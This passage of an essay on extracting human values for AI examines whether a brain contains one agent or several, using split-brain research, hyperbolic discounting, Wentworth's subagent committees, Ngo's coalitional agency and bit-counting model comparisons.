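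The same commenter worried about people whose social circles reward them for refusing to reconsider their moral views. Ku answered that such pressures are biases, which her method avoids by following only the correct reasoning from a person's standards. This works if the refusal is only a reaction to pressure. But a person may also hold the standard that she ought not to question her faith. Presumably, Ku would let the person's other standards overrule this one if they were strong enough, and otherwise the continuations in which the person reconsiders would score low on optimality.

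### Distortion and taste

Ku's definition of a distortion partly accommodates the commenter's objection that one person's bias may be another's taste. Since a distortion is a change that the person's own higher-order standards don't govern, the same change can be a distortion in one person and not in another. Suppose two women start to enjoy cigars because they associate the smell with a happy summer. One thinks she should follow whatever gives her harmless pleasure, and the other thinks she should not let accidents of memory decide what she likes. The first can adopt the new taste by her own standards, but for the second it remains a distortion.

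The commenter also objected that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions, and that removing those distortions should leave everyone with the same perfect norm. Ku replied that she mostly doesn't believe in norms that apply to all agents. She expects human standards to overlap because of our shared evolution, with subtle differences due to development and environment. Even people with the same standard could have different values if that standard took their current state into account, as "follow harmless pleasures" does.

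This reply lets the first woman's liking for cigars count as a value, but it leaves the standards unexamined. If Turner and Pope are right, people acquire their standards as they acquire their other values, through reward and association. Suppose the second woman distrusts accidents of memory only because a teacher she admired used to say so. If Ku's method models her brain after she has adopted the teacher's view, that view helps determine what counts as a distortion, but if it models her brain a year earlier, before she had this standard, adopting the view by mere association is itself a distortion.

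Ku could say that any method has to start with the person as she is, and that her other standards can still overrule the teacher's. But if she would keep the teacher's view on reflection once she held it, and would never reach it on reflection otherwise, the AI will attribute different values to her depending on when it models her brain.

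## One agent or several in a single brain

Until now we have looked for one set of preferences in each brain. Suppose the forager has a second circuit like the first, which senses shade instead of food and has its own setting for wanting it. When food is on the left and shade is on the right, the animal usually goes left. We can describe it as one agent that values food at 3 and shade at 2, or as two agents that compete for control of the same legs. An AI serving the animal would bring food under the first description, but under the second it would have to decide how much to do for the agent that usually loses.

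Whether the two circuits are one agent or several is a different question from Hemmo and Shenker's many-minds problem, in which several computations each occupy the whole brain. The circuits are separate parts of one brain, so Chalmers's conditions on implementation allow either description.

### What would count as evidence

We would have better evidence that a brain contains several agents if each part had its own beliefs and changed its methods to get what it wanted. Conflicting wants don't show this, because a single shopper can weigh price against quality. Nor does a habit that persists against someone's wishes, because a habit doesn't switch methods when the usual one fails.

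With a causal model of the brain, we could give false information to one part and see whether another part still acted on the truth. We could also offer the same options in different orders. A single agent with steady preferences that accepts every improvement will end up with the best option whatever the order, but a coalition may not. We could also look for one part acting against another, as when a smoker hides her cigarettes in the morning to stop herself smoking in the evening. None of these tests is decisive. For example, a single agent who expected her preferences to change would hide the cigarettes too.

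### Patients with divided brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves. In the classic experiments, a patient who saw a picture on the left often couldn't name it but could pick out the matching object with the left hand. Giulio Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) gives the usual interpretation, that each hemisphere has its own private experience, though some information, such as emotional arousal, probably reaches both through deeper structures.

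*Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) presents three statements that can't all be true: each person has one mind, produced by one integrated brain; split-brain surgery leaves two separate conscious experiences; and patients' experience, as they report it and others observe it, is largely unified. Roger Sperry, who led the classic research, tried to disprove the third, while other researchers reject the second.

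In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the two-minds interpretation by testing two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. If each hemisphere were a separate observer, the patients should have needed the left hand to report things on the left, and speech or the right hand to report things on the right. But they could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, with either hand or in words. They couldn't reliably compare shapes on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguished automatic processes, which are split, from conscious ones, which remain unified.

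Two patients is a small sample, and the deeper connections might carry enough information for one hemisphere to report roughly what the other has seen. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, including Pinto, concluded in their 2020 review *Split-Brain* that the evidence did not yet settle whether consciousness is divided.

For someone extracting values, the hemispheres' preferences matter more than the number of experiences. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023) describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. The patients report a misbehaving limb rather than another personality, although the behavior looks like a conflict between two agents. Even if the hand acts on a separate preference, the operation may have produced that separation. In Tononi's theory, one integrated system becomes two when the connections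 between the hemispheres are cut, so a split-brain patient is poor evidence about how many agents an intact brain contains.

### Sooner and later rewards

Research on intact brains has concentrated on impatience. Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if the choice were between $10 in a year and $11 in a year and a day. Economists often describe this with two numbers between 0 and 1, β and δ. A reward u is worth u today and βδᵗu after a delay t. If β is 0.8 and δ is nearly 1, $11 tomorrow is worth about $8.80 today, which is less than $10. When both rewards are a year away, β reduces them equally, so the $11 is worth more.

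In 2004 Samuel McClure and three colleagues proposed that β and δ come from different brain systems. They scanned 14 people choosing between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, with delays of up to six weeks. Several regions associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Regions in the lateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex were active for every choice. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, these lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were more active than the reward regions. In *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007) extended the result to thirsty people choosing between drinks a few minutes apart.

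In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, Kable and Glimcher (2007) offered people a choice between a fixed sum immediately and a later sum that varied in size and delay. They used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued the later sum. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex, all of which McClure's team had assigned to the impatient system, followed this value. This suggests that one system values both immediate and delayed rewards. The regions in the earlier study may have been more active because people valued money today more highly. McClure's team had tried to rule this out by adjusting for value, but they assumed a constant discount rate of 7.5% a week, which leaves out any special attraction of getting money today.

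Later work has not produced a simple division. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* (2015) still presents the two views as rivals, and cites evidence that one region combines healthiness and taste in food choices. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) describes the weighing of options available at different times as highly distributed across the brain.

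Kable and Glimcher's finding is good evidence against separate patient and impatient systems for valuing rewards. But the number of systems doesn't determine the number of agents. Two systems could each supply a term in one utility function, as β and δ both do in one formula, and a single region could represent the outcome of a bargain between other parts of the brain.

### Bargaining with later selves

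The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats the same person at different times as several parties, without dividing the brain. He starts from evidence that people and animals discount rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience.

Suppose the smoker values an evening cigarette at 5 and feeling well the next day at 9, and k is 1 per day. Three days beforehand, the cigarette is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and feeling well is worth 9/5 = 1.8, so she plans not to smoke. On the evening itself, the cigarette is worth 5 and feeling well is worth 9/2 = 4.5, so she smokes.

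Ainslie compares a smoker's successive selves to players in a repeated game. Each wants to smoke on her own evening and have the others abstain. Tonight's self will abstain only if she thinks smoking would set a precedent. If she expects her choice to determine whether she smokes on the next three evenings and how well she feels on the days after them, the cigarettes are worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.67 = 9.17 and feeling well is worth 4.5 + 3 + 2.25 = 9.75, so she has a reason to keep her rule. Ainslie thinks willpower consists largely of such rules, which hold as long as each self believes breaking them would lead later selves to break them too.

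Suppose a smoker plans on Monday to quit, but wants a cigarette at nine one evening. An AI that obeyed her in the evening would light the cigarette, and one that obeyed her plan would hide the packet. Schrage makes a similar point about software agents in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's 1978 article on managing oneself. In his example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any contract renewal above 5%, then orders it at 11 p.m. to push one through. Whether the agent follows the earlier instruction or the later one, it sides with one of the finance chief's selves against another.

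Schrage would have the agent record the conflict, and he gives authority to instructions that someone wrote after reflection and away from temptation. This is sensible for decisions about contracts and smoking, but it favours the self who plans over the self who later has to follow the plan. Ainslie himself warned that personal rules can become compulsions, and a man who never lets himself enjoy anything may also have written his rules calmly and well in advance.

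### A committee whose members have vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the logic of choice to argue for several agents. His example is someone who prefers pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain pizza, and likes both toppings together best, but won't trade one topping for the other in either direction.

Wentworth's agent will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza or the reverse, but it is not indifferent between them. An indifferent agent that likes extra cheese would give up a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza with extra cheese. Wentworth's agent accepts extra cheese on either pizza but still refuses that trade. No single utility function over pizzas fits this behavior, because the refusals in both directions would require the two pizzas to have equal utility, and the mushroom pizza with extra cheese would then be better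 than both.

A committee of two easily fits this behavior. One member cares about pepperoni, the other about mushrooms, and both like a little extra cheese. The committee accepts a trade only if it leaves neither member worse off.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 0 | 0 |
| pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| pepperoni, extra cheese | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| mushroom, extra cheese | 0.1 | 1.1 |
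| both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The trade from pepperoni to mushroom with extra cheese would take the pepperoni member from 1 to 0.1, so that member vetoes it. Nobody can exploit the committee by charging it for each trade in a circle, because every trade it accepts benefits at least one member and harms none, so its trades can never lead back to a worse pizza.

Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension. The same method covers preferences that depend on a person's route, if we treat each route as leading to a different state. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and the reverse after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth suspects that an AI reading a complete scan of a human brain would find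 several optimizers negotiating, not one.

If a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, however, then someone's refusal to trade in either direction doesn't show that her brain contains two agents. She may lack information about the options, or just like to keep what she has. To show that there are two agents, we would have to find separate parts in the causal model of her brain, one that responds to pepperoni and one that responds to mushrooms, each able to block a trade.

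### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that members do better by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and trade it for another only when both prefer the new one.

| Utility for | sausage | pepperoni | mushroom | anchovy | cheese |
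|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes stop them from getting there by way of anchovy. Suppose that over a year they would have 30 chances to move from mushroom to anchovy and 60 to move from anchovy to pepperoni. John agrees never to veto the first kind of move, and David agrees to veto the second kind only when a coin lands heads. They now move into anchovy 30 times and out of it about 30 times. The number of anchovy pizzas stays roughly the same, while about 30 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each friend gains about 30 units of utility.

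More generally, Wentworth and Lorell argue that members can choose randomized contracts that fill in the missing preferences and benefit everyone, until the group acts like a single utility maximizer. Their argument is intuitive, not a full proof, and it requires members to agree about which trades are likely and to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If it holds, we might expect evolution or reflection to have unified a person's preferences.

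In a brain, something also has to enforce the contract. David will want his veto back whenever the coin goes against him. The smoker is in the same position tonight when she remembers Monday's plan, and on Ainslie's account her only assurance that the bargain will hold is her expectation that later selves will follow her example. The argument also doesn't determine which unified agent will result, since different bargains produce different utility functions. An AI that assumed the parts would eventually agree, and acted on that agreement in advance, would be choosing the bargain for them.

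### Coalitions and rules for combining values

AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that a coalition should become a single utility maximizer. In his theory of *coalitional agency*, an agent consists of parts that cooperate and compete, and these parts may have parts of their own. An agent's past, present and future selves are one example. Ngo's list of his students' recent projects includes a study of these selves as players in a game with both shared and conflicting interests.

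Ngo argues against the standard result, due to the economist John Harsanyi, that under plausible assumptions a group of utility maximizers can combine into a larger one only by adding up the members' utilities with fixed weights. He points out that this divides a cake badly. If two people each want as much of it as possible, the weighted sum gives everything to the person with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the total is the same however they split the cake, so the slightest extra consideration can give it all to one of them. He prefers procedures that each member has reason to follow honestly, such as letting one person cut and the other choose. For a whole agent, he suggests something like a prediction market for beliefs, an auction for plans and a vote for values. This is a sketch, and nobody has shown that a brain works this way.

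The example of the man with the biscuit shows how much depends on the procedure. Suppose his appetite and his concern for his nephew are two parties with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the value of an outcome to each is just a number of biscuits. Suppose also that an AI has ten biscuits to give out.

| Rule for combining the parties | Biscuits for the man | Biscuits for his nephew |
|---|---|---|
| highest weighted sum | 10 | 0 |
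| a lottery for each biscuit, with chances equal to the weights | about 7 | about 3 |
| equal division | 5 | 5 |
| each party can veto a change | all, if the AI offers them to him first | all, if the AI offers them to the nephew first |

The man's brain might contain a mechanism that follows one of these rules, and the AI could copy it. But he may not endorse the way it settles conflicts, just as the smoker doesn't endorse the way her evenings usually go. The AI could instead use his own higher-order standards. Ku does something similar when she combines a person's possible futures with a social welfare function, and that function also has to come from somewhere. If the parties have their own standards, appetite will favour the weighted sum and concern for the nephew will favour equal division. To choose between them, the AI needs a rule for combining standards, and whoever supplies it has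 made a choice about what the man should value.

### Counting the bits

Ku's criteria lean towards a single agent, because they look for one coherent agent and favour choices that serve its utilities. A committee that passes up a trade both members would welcome does poorly by that standard, even if each member is perfectly rational.

A complexity penalty is a more even-handed way to compare one agent with several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we describe 1,024 of someone's choices. A single-agent model takes 140 bits to state and gets 20 choices wrong. At 10 bits for each correction, the total is 340 bits. A two-member committee needs another 50 bits for the second member's utilities and their location in the brain, and 15 for the rule that combines the two members. If it gets only 4 choices wrong, its total is 245 bits, which makes it the better description.

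But if the extra mistakes all came from the person's refusal to swap one good thing for another, we could give the single agent an attachment to whatever it already has. If this takes 20 bits and leaves the same 4 mistakes, the total is 200 bits, and the single agent becomes the shorter description. More data about choices won't reverse this result, because both descriptions now predict the same choices. Ku's requirement to compress the brain's whole causal workings might reverse it, since a brain with two separate circuits would need a description of both anyway. Ainslie's successive selves add the fewest bits, because one discounting formula generates them all.

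The penalty also excludes parties that explain too few choices. If each new party takes 65 bits and each corrected choice saves 10 bits, a party has to explain at least seven choices to be included. If the man's concern for his nephew decided only six of the 1,024 choices, the shortest description would treat those six as mistakes, and the AI would give the nephew nothing.
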